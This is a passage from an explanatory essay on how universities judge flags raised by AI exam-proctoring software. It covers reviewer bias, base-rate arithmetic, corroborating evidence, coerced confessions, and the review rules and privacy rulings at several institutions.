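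The researchers also found tentative signs that decisions based on AI signals were less prone to this bias than decisions based on human evaluation alone. One possible reason is that a signal gives the proctor a narrower question. Deciding whether two passages match leaves less room for an impression of the person than deciding whether the person seems shifty.

The results for the planted alerts are a reason not to rely on this finding, because they differed by nationality even though every decision started from an AI signal. A correct signal may leave little room for bias, but proctors have to use their own judgment to reject a false one, and nationality could influence that judgment. The software can also be biased, as the Louisville study found for skin tone. Proctors who consistently followed biased software would agree with one another while treating students unequally.

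### Instructors who are never compared

Duolingo could identify its strict proctors because many people review the same kind of test under the same rules. A university instructor usually reviews only their own students. An instructor with 30 sessions and a long-run reporting rate of 5 percent would expect to report one or two students, so reporting none or four would be weak evidence of how strict they are. Nobody else watches the recordings, so nobody finds out whether a colleague would have cleared a student the instructor reported.

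Balash, Korkes and colleagues (2023), in *Educators' Perspectives of Using (or Not Using) Online Exam Proctoring*, give an idea of how differently instructors at one institution approach proctoring software. In December 2021 they invited all 3,460 people who had taught at George Washington University in the previous academic year to take a survey. 125 people completed it, 26 of whom had used online proctoring.

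The 26 users disagreed about whether the tools worked. Eleven thought proctoring made students less likely to cheat, eleven disagreed and four were neutral. Sixteen believed the software caught cheating no more than half the time. Ten reported that it had identified potential cheating in their own exams. Three complained of inconsistent reports, and two suspected that some of their students had cheated but could not determine which ones.

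One instructor in the medical school stopped using the camera halfway through. Students had become so anxious that they emailed to explain any movement they made, and the instructor "realized that it would be difficult to ever prove anyone was actually cheating." Another medical instructor valued the system even when it wasn't activated, because students would think someone was monitoring them. A student in that second course might never have a recording to review, while a student who behaved the same way elsewhere in the university might have several flags.

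The instructors also differed on the behaviour itself. One who had not used proctoring asked how they could penalise students for looking away from the screen when some were caring for a child or an elderly relative during the exam. Another, describing how the software worked, gave "looking down at table" as an example of suspicious activity. Neither was discussing a particular student, but they could easily reach different decisions about the same recording.

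Whether a student faced proctoring depended partly on the subject. Five of the six nursing instructors in the survey had used it, as had seven of the 12 in medicine, but none of the 16 in public health. Six users said their department required it. These numbers are too small to describe the whole university, and only 4.4 percent of those invited responded, so people with strong opinions may be over-represented. The survey also measured instructors' attitudes, not their judgments of a common set of recordings. Balash and colleagues had two researchers categorize the instructors' written answers and compare results until kappa, a measure of agreement, exceeded 0.7. Students' exam recordings rarely seem to receive a similar check.

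### Ignoring, settling and reporting

Instructors who agree about what happened can still respond differently. One may let the matter drop, another may talk to the student and lower the grade, and a third may refer the case. University records normally contain only the referrals, so a department with few recorded cases may have honest students, inattentive instructors or instructors who prefer to handle cheating themselves.

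Private settlements can be quick and humane, as the Boulder instructors suggested, but they depend on the instructor being willing to reconsider. A master's student at UC San Diego told the Los Angeles Times that his professor suspected him of using AI on a math assignment because his explanations were unusually detailed. The professor halved his grade, and the student could argue his case only afterwards, in office hours. The student now makes his explanations look more careless. This case concerned coursework, but an instructor could treat an exam flag the same way without any integrity office knowing.

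When instructors settle cases privately, information about a student also stays scattered among them. A student who cheats in four courses may receive four warnings, each from an instructor who believes it was a first offence. But a central record would keep weak suspicions as well as strong ones, and four false flags could look like a pattern.

Exam rules also differ between courses. At UCLA, students in one sociology class reported that they had to buy or borrow a mirror large enough to reflect their whole desk and to keep their camera on during an online test. In another course, students took an oral exam by video with their arms crossed or their hands behind their heads. One student in the sociology class had an accommodation that let her take snack breaks and write notes on paper. She felt that the proctoring treated any movement as suspect, and she dropped the class. A reviewer who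 knew the class rules but not her accommodation would probably have counted her movements against her.

Many campuses leave AI policy to individual instructors too. Some let students cite AI in drafts, while Berkeley's law school banned nearly all use of it in 2026. Lee Rainie, who directs a center on digital life at Elon University, told the newspaper that his surveys had found no consensus on what counts as cheating with AI. In *Out of my control*, Pokorny, Ballen and colleagues (2023) recorded complaints from science undergraduates about inconsistent conditions under remote proctoring.

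### Discretion and common thresholds

The best argument for leaving decisions to instructors is that they know the exam and the student. A common threshold such as "report anyone who looks away more than ten times" would not account for a question with a long calculation that makes students look away from the screen. Duolingo can use one set of rules because it runs one test, in which nobody may write notes or look away from the screen, whereas a university runs thousands of exams, some of them open-book.

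Local knowledge can also mislead reviewers. According to a lawyer who represents California students, one professor failed a student for using a formula he had not taught. Because he knew his course well, he found the formula suspicious and concluded that she had got it from AI, but she had learned it in another class. A colleague in his department might have recognized it. The university removed the F after the lawyer's firm intervened, but many students couldn't afford a lawyer.

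Common thresholds would at least make decisions comparable. It is hard to defend speaking privately to one student and referring another who did the same thing under the same rules. Students could also cite the threshold when they think an instructor has been unusually harsh. But a bad threshold would affect students in every class, while a harsh instructor affects only their own. Requiring instructors to report every case above the threshold would also put some students through a formal process when a conversation could have settled the matter.

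Much of this conflict disappears if instructors decide what their exams permit, and write it down beforehand, while the university sets one standard for what a reviewer must have seen before reporting someone. Instructors can then have different rules on scratch paper, and reviewers can still agree on what an unexplained glance means in an exam that forbids scratch paper. The standard has to describe behavior that a second person could confirm on the recording. It can't be a suspicion level, because instructors choose different weights.

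Instructors would still apply that description differently, and a department could find out how differently in an afternoon. Everyone would read the same exam rules, watch the same ten two-minute clips and record a verdict on each, and the department would compare the results. If some of the clips showed volunteers who had agreed to cheat, the department would also learn whether the majority was right. It would need to repeat the exercise as staff and software changed, since Duolingo checks even its professional proctors every month.

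## How much a flag proves

Reviewers who agree about what happened in a recording still need to know how often similar flags are right. That depends on how often the software flags honest students and on what share of students cheat. Reviewers can't learn that share from a recording.

### Ten thousand exam sessions

Suppose a university holds 10,000 exam sessions, students cheat in 2 percent of them, and the software flags 80 percent of the sessions with cheating. Both percentages are assumptions, and the 80 percent is generous, since Proctorio put none of the six cheaters at Twente in its high band. Suppose the software also flags 1 percent of honest sessions by mistake, the rate Duolingo estimates for its copy-typing detector.

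If students cheat in 200 of 10,000 sessions, and the software flags 160 of these and 98 of the 9,800 honest sessions, then 160 of its 258 flags are correct, or 62 percent. The software wrongly flags only one in 100 honest sessions, but more than one in three of its flags are wrong because honest sessions outnumber dishonest ones by 49 to 1.

The table models review of the flags using the acceptance rates from Duolingo's planted-alert experiment. Proctors accepted 91 percent of genuine alerts and 50 percent of invented alerts under the original guidelines, and 87 percent and 29 percent under the revised guidelines. The last column repeats the calculation for software that flags 10 percent of honest sessions, a rate that is also assumed.

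| | 1% of honest sessions flagged | 10% of honest sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 160 true, 98 false | 160 true, 980 false |
| Share of flags that are right | 62% | 14% |
| Upheld under the original guidelines | 146 true, 49 false | 146 true, 490 false |
| Share of upheld flags that are right | 75% | 23% |
| Upheld under the revised guidelines | 139 true, 28 false | 139 true, 284 false |
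| Share of upheld flags that are right | 83% | 33% |

The 10 percent rate is plausible. Duolingo's 1 percent is for one detector at one threshold, and a product with ten detectors, each wrongly flagging a different 1 percent of honest sessions, would reach 10 percent. Broad settings can flag a much larger share of exams. According to *ExamSoft Flagged 80% of Exams for Review Last Sem*, in the student magazine Critic, the University of Otago in New Zealand asked ExamSoft for broad parameters, and the software flagged 6,670 of 8,188 exams in one semester. Staff read the comments attached to the flags, watched 351 videos, investigated 13 cases and confirmed ten. That is one confirmed case for every 667 flagged exams, although staff may have missed others in the videos they didn't watch. Eighty-seven students received their grades late.

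Cheating may also be much more common than 2 percent. If students cheated in 20 percent of the sessions, 95 percent of the unreviewed flags in the 1 percent column would be correct, as would 67 percent of those in the 10 percent column. An instructor with good reason to think cheating is widespread can therefore take a flag more seriously.

Neither the number of flags nor the number that reviewers uphold is such a reason. ProctorU analyzed three million of its 2021 exams and found some kind of misconduct in about 7 percent, according to The New York Times' *Accused of Cheating by an Algorithm* (2022). That figure counts what ProctorU's proctors confirmed, so it isn't an estimate of the base rate. In the example's 10 percent column, reviewers using the revised guidelines would uphold 423 flags, although only 200 sessions involved cheating, and they would miss 61 of those 200.

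The calculation assumes all of Duolingo's genuine alerts were correct, but Belzak and colleagues don't know how many were. This matters little, because even if proctors accepted every correct alert, the 83 percent would rise only to 85. The rejection rate for false alerts matters more. If proctors rejected real false alerts half as often as planted ones, the 83 percent would fall to 69.

The example also doesn't fit Duolingo's own results very well. With this mix of flags, proctors under the revised guidelines would reject 35 percent of all genuine alerts, but Duolingo's proctors rejected 13 percent. Copy-typing may be more common among Duolingo's test takers than 2 percent, so that more of the alerts are correct. Or its proctors may accept real false alarms far more often than planted ones. The published figures fit both explanations.

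At a hearing, a 62 percent probability would meet the balance of probabilities standard. A panel that applied the standard this way to every flag in the 1 percent column would find against 98 honest students. In the 10 percent column, a flag falls well short of the standard even after a careful review. Panels rarely know which column applies, because vendors seldom publish how often their software flags honest students.

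### What a second look adds

Statisticians measure the strength of evidence with a likelihood ratio, which is how often the evidence turns up among guilty people divided by how often it turns up among innocent ones. In the example, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 80 (80 percent divided by 1 percent). Before the flag, the odds that a student cheated are 1 to 49. Multiplying by 80 gives odds of 80 to 49, or the same 62 percent chance. If the software flags 10 percent of honest sessions, the ratio drops to 8. A proctor's decision to accept an alert had a ratio of 3 under Duolingo's revised guidelines (87 divided by 29) and 1.8 under the original ones.

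Reviewers can multiply the likelihood ratios of separate pieces of evidence only if the pieces are independent, so that an innocent cause of one doesn't also produce the other. When the software flags a student for looking away, a reviewer's note confirming it has a ratio of about 1 and adds nothing, because the reviewer would write the same note about an honest student who looked away.

Watching the clip can produce new evidence if the reviewer notices something the software didn't measure, such as a pencil, a whispered question or a hand reaching under the desk. That evidence is only partly independent of the flag, though, because the software chose which moment to show.

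To check whether two pieces of evidence are independent, a reviewer can assume that the innocent explanation is true and ask whether the second piece would still be likely. A student working on scratch paper would be expected to look down, pause and then answer, so none of these actions supports a suspicion of cheating, but a text message asking a friend for the answer would.

Repeated flags can also have a single cause. Ten suspicious Canvas entries may only mean that one student's laptop stayed logged in for ten questions. Yet at Dartmouth's medical school, the sanctions depended on the number of questions and exams for which Canvas had recorded activity, according to *Cheating investigation embroils Geisel in controversy* in The Dartmouth, the college's student newspaper. The number of exams the school searched also matters. If it searched 3,000, as one student said, misleading activity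 on about one exam in 175 could have produced the 17 cases without any cheating.

### A student who looked down

In February 2022, a 17-year-old at Broward College in Florida took a remote biology exam proctored by Honorlock, for a class that never met in person. A few days later, her professor emailed her that Honorlock had flagged her and that a review of the video had shown her "frequently looking down and away from the screen before answering questions." The professor gave her a zero and referred her to the dean of student affairs.

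The New York Times said one accused student's case was rare because she received the evidence, a 50-second clip from a recording of about an hour. The software had put a red flag, its mark for highly suspicious behavior, about a minute into the test. In the clip, she scrolls through four questions without answering any and seems to look down after reading each one, once for as long as ten seconds. The Times concluded that she could have been looking at the table, a phone or notes.

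The student met the professor and the dean by video. She said she looks down to think and fiddles with her hands to jog her memory. The college found her responsible for "noncompliance with directions," kept the zero, and put a warning on her record.

The professor didn't respond to the newspaper, so her email is the only account of her reasons. The email indicates she had watched the video herself, and she may have relied on parts of it that the student never received. The college said privacy law prevented it from discussing the case, but that its faculty "exercise their best judgment" about Honorlock's reports. It added that a first warning wouldn't stop a student from graduating or transferring credits. Honorlock's spokeswoman said the company never definitively identifies cheaters, and that it doesn't interpret students' actions because doing so can be difficult.

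On the published evidence, the finding rests on a single observation, that the student looked down. The software recorded it, the professor confirmed it, and the student agreed, but none of them had evidence of what she was looking at. Honest students also look down while thinking before they answer, so the timing is weak evidence of cheating. The charge of not following directions may have seemed easier to prove than cheating, but it also depends on what she was looking at, because the exam's rules, as the Times summarized them, prohibited looking offscreen to read notes.

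The college could have looked for better evidence, which might have cleared the student or strengthened the case against her. If she always looks down to think, she should have done so throughout the hour, including on questions she got wrong or left blank. This was her second exam in the course, so the college may have had an earlier recording to compare. It could also have checked whether her answers matched wording from a website.

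The student is Black, and Joy Buolamwini, who studies bias in facial analysis software, told the Times that a machine's label can feed confirmation bias and worsen the presumptions students of color already face. The Times didn't establish that skin tone had affected the flag. The student graduated that May and said she now tries to be "like a mannequin" during tests.

Sometimes a college admits that the software was wrong and still doesn't clear the student. The Ontario Ombudsman's *Please remain seated* describes a man studying for his real estate certification. A proctoring system mistakenly identified him as an impostor, recorded that he had left his seat, and locked him out. The college acknowledged the error but didn't clear him of cheating, so he complained to the ombudsman.

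### Better evidence than the flag

A phone, a page of notes or a second person in the recording is usually the strongest corroboration, because students seldom have an innocent reason to use them in a closed-book exam. The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA) has disciplined students on such evidence. In PQ Magazine's *Disciplinary committee orders student’s removal*, a committee found that a student had failed to keep his eyes on the screen, but it had also heard a door opening and closing, and the student whispering with someone who later appeared on camera. He had kept taking notes when the proctors asked him to show the room.

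In another ACCA case reported by PQ Magazine, the committee heard whispering and rustling paper and concluded that the student's eye movement showed he had seen a note. The same eye movement would have meant very little in a silent recording. Live proctors can also look for such evidence before it disappears. In a case ACCA (2025) heard, a proctor noticed another person in the room and the student looking offscreen, and an intervention specialist asked the student to turn the camera around the room. An instructor who opens a recording three days later cannot ask for this.

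Messages are nearly as strong if they contain exam questions or answers and clearly involve the accused student. Messages between other people are much weaker. *Academic misconduct* (2023), from the Office of the Independent Adjudicator, which handles student complaints in England and Wales, summarizes a complaint in which log-in records showed that a student had finished an online exam in less than four minutes. Other students who finished quickly admitted that classmates who took the exam earlier had passed on information in a WhatsApp group.

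This makes it more likely that the student had seen the questions too, but the admissions were about other people. The student said they had prepared draft answers and adapted them quickly. According to EdCentral, the investigators made the student take a mock exam on the spot and decided from it that the student had seen the questions beforehand. The adjudicator found the complaint justified, and the university had to apologize and pay £6,000 for the distress it caused in handling the allegation.

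Matching answers can be strong evidence or nearly worthless. Honest students often give the same right answer, so shared mistakes are stronger evidence, especially unusual ones. But students who revise together may learn the same mistakes. In another case that the Office of the Independent Adjudicator published in 2023, an investigator decided that two undergraduates had colluded because they were unlikely to have memorized so much material in such similar words. The students replied that they had studied together and learned the material in a form that was easy to remember. The adjudicator upheld their complaint.

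Statistical tests for copied answers need a lot of copying to work. In simulations, one such test from 1997 performed well only when a student had copied at least 20 percent of the answers on an 80-question exam or 30 percent on a 40-question exam. Even a good test is easy to misread. If two honest students have a 4 percent chance of giving the same wrong answer to a question, about 31 of the 780 possible pairs in a class of 40 would match on that question without anyone cheating. The 4 percent is therefore not the chance that a matching pair is innocent.

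An oral follow-up, in which the student explains their answers to an examiner, counts as independent evidence because its errors differ in kind from those of webcam software. But it tests what the student knows on the day of the interview, by which time a cheater may have learned the material or an honest student may have forgotten it. The Office of the Independent Adjudicator's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025) describes a student whose university held an oral exam after Turnitin, a text-checking program, reported AI-generated content in their coursework. The examiners thought the student understood the work poorly. The student appealed, saying the long delay since submission had affected their recall, and the adjudicator found the complaint justified.

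Anxiety can distort the result as well. In *New research shows students experience extreme anxiety when accused of academic misconduct*, Curtis and White (2026) surveyed 22 Australian students who had been through investigations, and more than half reported extremely severe anxiety at the time. The sample was small and the students were recalling past events, but a nervous performance in front of investigators is clearly poor evidence of guilt. Examiners would learn more by talking to the student within a few days and asking about unflagged questions too, so that they can compare the student's explanations.

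A student's explanation is weak evidence for either side if nobody checks it, since guilty and innocent students can both say they were thinking. It becomes useful when it gives the reviewer something to check. If a student says they were calculating on paper, the reviewer can ask for the paper and see whether the calculations fit the questions on screen at the flagged moments. A lawyer interviewed by the Los Angeles Times tells students to keep notes, version histories and even texts to friends about late nights in the library. Records like these can also mislead. One UCLA student said she faced an accusation partly because her Google Docs time stamps were close together, after she had written her assignments in another app and pasted them in.

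### Exam scores

An instructor might also compare a flagged student's score with the same student's result on a supervised exam. Roberto Serrano, an economist at Brown University, made a similar comparison for a whole class in spring 2026. He gave his 86 students a closed-book midterm to take at home. They averaged 96 out of 100, although he considered the exam harder than earlier midterms, on which classes had averaged between 65 and 80. After he announced a supervised final, 27 students dropped the course or skipped the exam, and the remaining 59 averaged about 49. Serrano concluded that at least 50 students had used AI on the midterm.

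In *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance*, Chad Topaz and Utsav Bahl tested whether innocent explanations could account for these scores. A harder exam or an anxious class should lower everyone's marks by a similar amount and leave the best students near the top. The correlation between the two exams (1 if the scores moved together perfectly, 0 if they were unrelated) should then have been roughly 0.4 to 0.7, but it was 0.06.

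The researchers also shuffled the final scores at random among the students many times and found that the real pairs of scores were no more closely related than the shuffled ones. This test would have detected a relationship of the expected strength more than 90 percent of the time. They then simulated classes in which nobody cheated, and these almost never looked like the Brown class, even when students' abilities changed by very different amounts between the exams.

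When the final tested knowledge unrelated to the midterm, up to 41 percent of simulated honest classes matched the Brown results. Serrano wrote both exams for the same course, which makes that explanation less plausible, but the scores alone can't rule it out. They show that students' midterm results barely predicted their results on the final, but not why.

Comparisons of exam scores are even less useful for accusing an individual. Topaz and Bahl fitted a model that treats a class as a mixture of students whose two scores are related and students whose scores are not, and it gave the unrelated group a weight of 96.5 percent. For simulated classes without any cheating, the same model gave average weights from 16 to 85 percent, so the weight can't be read as the share of cheaters. They also calculated a probability for each student but declined to publish these because a ranked list would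 look like evidence against individuals. An honest student could have had a bad day, and a cheater could have done well on both exams.

The result applies to one class, and nobody has released the scores of the 27 students who left. The statistical case against a single flagged student whose marks fall on a supervised exam is weaker still, because comparing two scores gives no pattern across a class to test. Earlier research found a correlation of only about 0.58 between the same people's scores on supervised and unsupervised tests, so large changes in rank are common. Serrano's remedy, voiding the midterm for everyone and giving the final more weight, fits the evidence better than 50 separate accusations would have.

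Topaz and Bahl recommend steps for future disputes that would also improve a misconduct file. They advise investigators to estimate how often each innocent explanation occurs before testing it, and to try their method on cases where they know the truth. If investigators can't make an estimate, they should say so instead of choosing a convenient figure.

### Confessions that end the process

An admission may look like the best corroboration, and many instructors probably stop investigating when they get one. In *Pleading Innocents*, Edkins and Dervan (2012) tested how far an admission can be trusted. They told 76 students that the study was about how people solve logic problems and that some of the problems had to be solved alone. In one group, a supposed participant working for the researchers asked for help with those problems, and the students who helped broke the rule. Nobody asked the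 other students for help.

The experimenter then accused every student of giving the same wrong answers as their partner. Students could admit it and lose their course credit for taking part, or take the case to a review board. The experimenter said the board found 80 to 90 percent of students guilty, and that losing would also mean ethics training or a semester-long ethics class. Of the 37 guilty students, 33 admitted cheating, as did 22 of the 39 innocent ones.

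A confession obtained this way has a likelihood ratio of about 1.6 (89 percent divided by 56 percent), slightly lower than that of a proctor's verdict under Duolingo's original guidelines. If the 423 students whose flags reviewers would uphold in the 10 percent column confessed at the rates in this experiment, about 285 would admit cheating, and 160 of those would be innocent. An instructor who saw two thirds of the accused confess would naturally conclude that the software was usually right.

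Confessing had only minor consequences for the students in the experiment. Someone facing a zero or a note on their record might hold out longer, though they would also have more to lose at a hearing. What students believe about the hearing seems to matter. In a small pilot, where students apparently weren't warned that most students lost their hearings, only nine of 28 innocent students chose to confess. Edkins and Dervan found no significant difference between the lighter and heavier penalties, but the experiment was so small that they could easily have missed one. Their method adapts what the systematic review *Interview and interrogation methods and their effects on true and false confessions* calls the cheating paradigm, one of the two most common designs in experiments on confession.

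Something similar may have happened at Dartmouth. Students told The Dartmouth that they had less than two days to submit evidence and that advisers said things would go well if they confessed. The dean denied that the school gave such advice. WBZ NewsRadio reported that one first-year student admitted guilt to the school but told The New York Times that he had not cheated. In April 2021, the school sanctioned ten students, and its spokeswoman pointed out that several had admitted the conduct.

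About a month later, the school dropped every charge after new information from Canvas's provider, including those against students who had confessed, according to Valley News' *Dartmouth Drops Cheating Charges Against Medical Students* (2021). Some of the confessions may have been true, but the log data had prompted all of them, and once the school lost confidence in the data, it didn't treat the confessions as sufficient on their own. EFF wrote that students who could get help from technical experts had their charges dropped sooner, so the pressure to confess probably fell hardest on those who couldn't.

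Long delays, like threats, can push students to admit to cheating. Louisiana State University received 1,488 misconduct cases in fall 2025 and still had 693 open on January 14, 2026, according to WBRZ (2026), a local television station. In Black Enterprise's *LSU Community Is In Shambles Due To AI ‘Cheating’ Allegations*, a student whose instructor accused her of using AI said she had admitted it because she needed her grades for a scholarship and an appeal would have taken too long. Her account is anonymous, and she had an obvious reason to deny cheating later. But a university with a backlog like this can't tell from an admission whether a student cheated or only wanted the case settled quickly.

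An admission is stronger evidence when nobody has offered anything in return and it contains details that investigators can check. In a case the Office of the Independent Adjudicator published in 2025, a student told examiners in an oral exam that AI had helped write their dissertation. The university could compare this with the form on which the student had declared no use of AI, and the adjudicator rejected the student's complaint.

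In one of the adjudicator's 2023 cases, by contrast, a university excluded a postgraduate for posting an exam question on a website. On appeal, the student said they had taken the blame for someone else's post because they expected leniency. The adjudicator found the complaint partly justified. The retraction may have been false, since guilty students also have reasons to withdraw a confession. Before anyone discussed penalties, an investigator could have asked which account the student had used to post the question, and checked the confession on the day the student made it.

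## Rules that require independent evidence before a referral

An instructor with 150 students is unlikely to check confessions or flags carefully unless the university's rules require it. Universities that use proctoring software have written such rules, but the rules differ on whether a flag alone can support a report, who must watch the recording, and what the report must contain.

### Four universities

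Chico State has instructors review flags themselves and tells them not to rely on a flag alone. But it doesn't require them to take training before using Proctorio or to have a colleague look at the recording. An instructor who ignored the advice would probably face no consequences unless the student contested the case.

Texas A&M University-Commerce also relies on instructors but gives them less freedom. A dean must approve each instructor's use of Proctorio, and the university activates it for a course only after the instructor has taken the training. Only the instructor of record may judge a recording, which excludes student workers and most graduate assistants. Instructors also have a reason to do the review, because under the university's undated rules, an accusation that cites no specifics from the recording will not be sustained if the student appeals.

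The Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences (AUAS) separated the people who reviewed recordings from the people who judged them. According to AUAS's *Online Proctoring*, Proctorio gave each student a risk score based on parameters set by the university. Trained staff checked every student's identity but looked at other data only if the score gave them a reason, following a protocol that the university had drawn up in consultation with the faculty. A reviewer who found a potential case of fraud wrote an official report, and the examination board investigated and decided the case. AUAS stopped using online proctoring from the 2022–23 academic year, except for students whose programs require study abroad. It doesn't explain why.

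At McMaster University in Ontario, instructors get a summary of flags from Respondus Monitor but have to go through the Academic Integrity Office to watch the video, according to the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *Privacy Complaint PI21-00001* (2024).

| University | Who watches the recording | Can a flag alone support a report? | What the report must contain |
|---|---|---|---|
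| Chico State | The instructor | No | Whatever the general conduct procedures require |
| Texas A&M University-Commerce | Only the instructor of record | Not if the student appeals | Specifics from the recording |
| AUAS, mostly ended in 2022 | Trained central reviewers, then the examination board | No, a reviewer must first find potential fraud | An official report under the protocol |
| McMaster | The instructor, with the integrity office's permission | No, a charge can follow only after the instructor has reviewed the video | Not stated in the commissioner's report |

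All four universities want a person to review the flag before a case goes further, but none clearly requires corroboration, which is evidence whose errors come from a different source than the flag's. The professor at Broward College wrote that the student kept looking down before answering. That detail from the recording would probably satisfy the Texas rule, although it only repeats what the software had flagged. AUAS listed excessive looking away as possible fraud, so a reviewer there could also have reported a student for glancing at the desk.

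The honor board members whom Casagrand and colleagues interviewed at Boulder said they would want more than Proctorio data, but that was their opinion, not a written rule. Wake Forest University's *For Instructors: Reporting a Case* has a written rule for software that claims to detect AI-generated text. An instructor may include a detector's report in the case file, but the university won't accept it as sufficient by itself. The file should also contain course materials, such as the syllabus and the assignment's instructions, and may include Canvas user data. A proctoring rule could ask for the same things. With the exam's instructions in the file, a panel would see that the student with the scratch paper was allowed to look down.

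### The McMaster investigation

A McMaster student complained about Respondus in January 2021 but didn't want the university to learn their name, so the privacy commissioner's office opened its own investigation. Commissioner Patricia Kosseim published the results in February 2024.

Kosseim found that McMaster could lawfully proctor exams online, even after the pandemic. Ontario law lets a public institution collect personal information that it needs for a lawful activity, and she accepted that Respondus Monitor could not work without the video, audio and biometric data it collects. But she found that McMaster had broken the law in how it handled that information. Students had to search several web pages to learn how the university used their information. Respondus used samples of their recordings to improve its product without their consent, and the contract didn't protect the recordings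 adequately.

McMaster had told Kosseim that it could choose proctored online exams for efficiency and commercial viability "irrespective of necessity." This troubled her, and she replied that the legal test of necessity still applied. She applied that test by asking whether the software needed the data to function. She didn't measure how accurately it detected cheating, though she warned that it might "see" signs of cheating where there were none.

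She considered McMaster's human oversight appropriate because an instructor reviews each flag and talks to the student if there is a concern. That seems generous, because instructors couldn't open recordings freely, even though McMaster's FAQ told students that their instructor would review the recording if the software flagged them. Between 2020 and the investigation, the university reviewed recordings in only two misconduct cases. It charged both students and described the recordings as integral to the evidence.

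In other cases, the instructor presumably had only the summary of flags. Keeping the videos closed protects students' privacy at home and stops an instructor from searching a student's recording out of curiosity or dislike. But a student may then have to explain a flag before anyone has seen the footage that could clear them. The commissioner's report doesn't include the number of flags, so it isn't clear whether instructors rarely suspected anyone or usually settled their suspicions by talking to the student.

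Kosseim recommended giving students a less formal way to challenge a flag before the misconduct process begins. They should be able to explain what happened and, where warranted, have the flag and any inferences based on it removed from their record. She also recommended that all students be able to choose an in-person exam instead. McMaster already provided human proctoring over Zoom for students with registered accommodations, 34 of them in 2020–21 and 32 the following year. Her other recommendations included consulting students, assessing the algorithm's likely effects and continuing to watch for bias. She gave McMaster six months to report on its progress.

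### What each design choice prevents

At AUAS, the faculty decided before each exam which behaviors would carry the most weight. Fixing the weights in advance stops an instructor from changing them to fit a suspicion, but it also stops anyone from correcting a weight that puts half the class at the top of the list. A university could allow corrections if they apply to everyone and the original weights stay on file. Before the exam started, AUAS also had students who could use scratch paper hold both sides up to the camera to show that it was blank. That doesn't rule out a second sheet under the desk, but it gives a reviewer some evidence for an innocent explanation.

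Central review, which Iowa made its default, mainly prevents flags from going unreviewed. It also means that reviewers with the same training check students in different courses. AUAS left the decision to the examination board so that reviewers did not judge their own suspicions. But central reviewers may still rely on the software to choose which recordings they watch. One student who cheated at Twente had a suspicion level of 13, and a reviewer who opened only recordings with high scores would probably not have watched that exam.

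A second reviewer can catch one person's mistake. Under the University of Arkansas' *Academic Integrity Process*, an associate dean reviews each allegation and forwards it to the integrity board only if there is enough evidence. The instructor doesn't issue a grade until the process ends. An associate dean could stop a report that contains only a flag, but without also watching the recording, would be less likely to notice that the instructor had misread it.

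Duolingo's proctors, by contrast, review each session independently. In the earlier example of 10,000 exam sessions, where the software flags 10 percent of honest ones, a single reviewer using Duolingo's revised guidelines would uphold 139 correct flags and 284 false ones. If a second reviewer checked those 423 flags with the same acceptance rates and made unrelated mistakes, 121 correct flags and 82 false ones would remain. The share of upheld flags that were correct would rise from 33 to 60 percent, though 18 more cheaters would escape. The improvement would probably be smaller in practice, because an ambiguous glance that misleads one reviewer will often mislead another. In the NASA experiment, adding a second person didn't reduce errors, so the second reviewer should at least work without knowing the first one's verdict.

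Requiring a written reason for a referral prevents an instructor from reporting only a number. "At 41:10 the student whispers the text of question 12, and a second voice answers" shows a colleague where to look and why an innocent explanation is unlikely, while "Suspicion level 72, looked away 14 times" only repeats the software's output. The form could also ask which innocent explanations the reviewer considered, starting with Chico State's list of permitted materials, accommodations and technical faults. Filling in such a form without watching the recording would be much harder than sending a ready-made message like Iowa's.

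Southern Utah University's *Process checklist for academic integrity violations* requires instructors who rely on detection software to explain to the student how it works and to share their evidence and reasons at the meeting. This disclosure lets the student answer the accusation. For a suspicion level, it would include the weights used to calculate the level. An instructor who can't explain those weights shouldn't use the level as evidence.

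Tennessee Tech's *Instructors* page tells instructors to report a suspected violation only after they have met with the student or the student has refused to meet. If they still believe there was a violation and want to deduct points for it, they must report it. This makes it harder for an instructor to lower a grade privately based on a flag. Instructors who don't want to deduct points can drop the matter without reporting it.

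Institutions can disclose a recording only until it is deleted. AUAS promised to delete recordings as soon as possible after assessing them, and Kosseim recommended that Respondus delete McMaster's data at least once a year. Deletion protects privacy, but a student who appeals late could lose footage that supports their account. McMaster deals with this by keeping recordings from misconduct investigations under a separate retention policy.

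Audits with planted false flags reveal which reviewers approve whatever the software reports. Duolingo used such audits before and after it changed its guidelines, and a university could do the same with old exams whose grades are final. Someone outside the review team would keep a list of the planted flags and stop any case based on one before anyone contacted a student.

Suppose reviewers accepted 12 of 40 planted flags, a rate of 30 percent with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 17 to 47 percent. That would be precise enough to show a department that it has a problem, but 40 flags spread among 20 instructors would be too few to identify which instructors were careless. The university would also have to tell students about the audits in advance. AUAS, for example, promised to use students' data only to detect fraud, and Kosseim objected when Respondus used recordings for a purpose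 students would not have expected.

### Whether the rules have had an effect

Duolingo measured how its new guidelines affected proctors' decisions, but the four universities' published rules include no comparable measurement. McMaster told the commissioner that its software deterred cheating, but the only outcome in her report is that the university had reviewed recordings in two cases. Chico State, Texas A&M University-Commerce and AUAS describe their procedures without reporting how many flags led to a referral or how many referrals failed. It would be useful to know, for instance, whether the Texas rule on appeals led instructors to watch more recordings, or whether so few students appealed that the rule had little effect.

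A university could measure the effect of requiring independent evidence by comparing referrals from the year before the rule with those from the year after. For each year, it would count the referrals that cited evidence other than the flag, the referrals that the panel dismissed, and the planted flags that reviewers accepted. The number of referrals alone would be misleading, because a drop could mean fewer false accusations or more ignored cheating.

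### The testing industry's standards

The Association of Test Publishers, a trade body for test owners and vendors, wrote the voluntary *Testing Industry Pledge Related to Online Proctoring Services* in 2021, soon after six senators had questioned proctoring companies. The association set the goal that test takers "are not falsely accused" and can challenge adverse decisions, but acknowledged in a footnote that no set of principles could easily provide absolute assurances.

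Under the pledge, test takers should receive a clear explanation of any AI before the exam. Organizations that use AI in proctoring should have supporting research, such as bias studies, and share suitable documentation with institutions considering the product. The research provision could help a university more than the promise about false accusations, because the university could ask for the research before buying and check whether it includes a false-flag rate.

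The Association of Test Publishers (ATP) and the National College Testing Association (NCTA) published more detailed standards in the fall of 2024. The *NCTA-ATP Online Observation of Tests Standards* page describes them as the first industry standards for online proctoring worldwide. The associations' draft for public comment, the ATP's *Assessment Industry Standards and Best Practices for the Online Observation of Tests*, distinguishes a proctor, who watches in real time, from an auditor, who reviews "all or portions" of the record afterwards. For exams without a proctor, the draft describes a record that remains available for a human reviewer "as needed."

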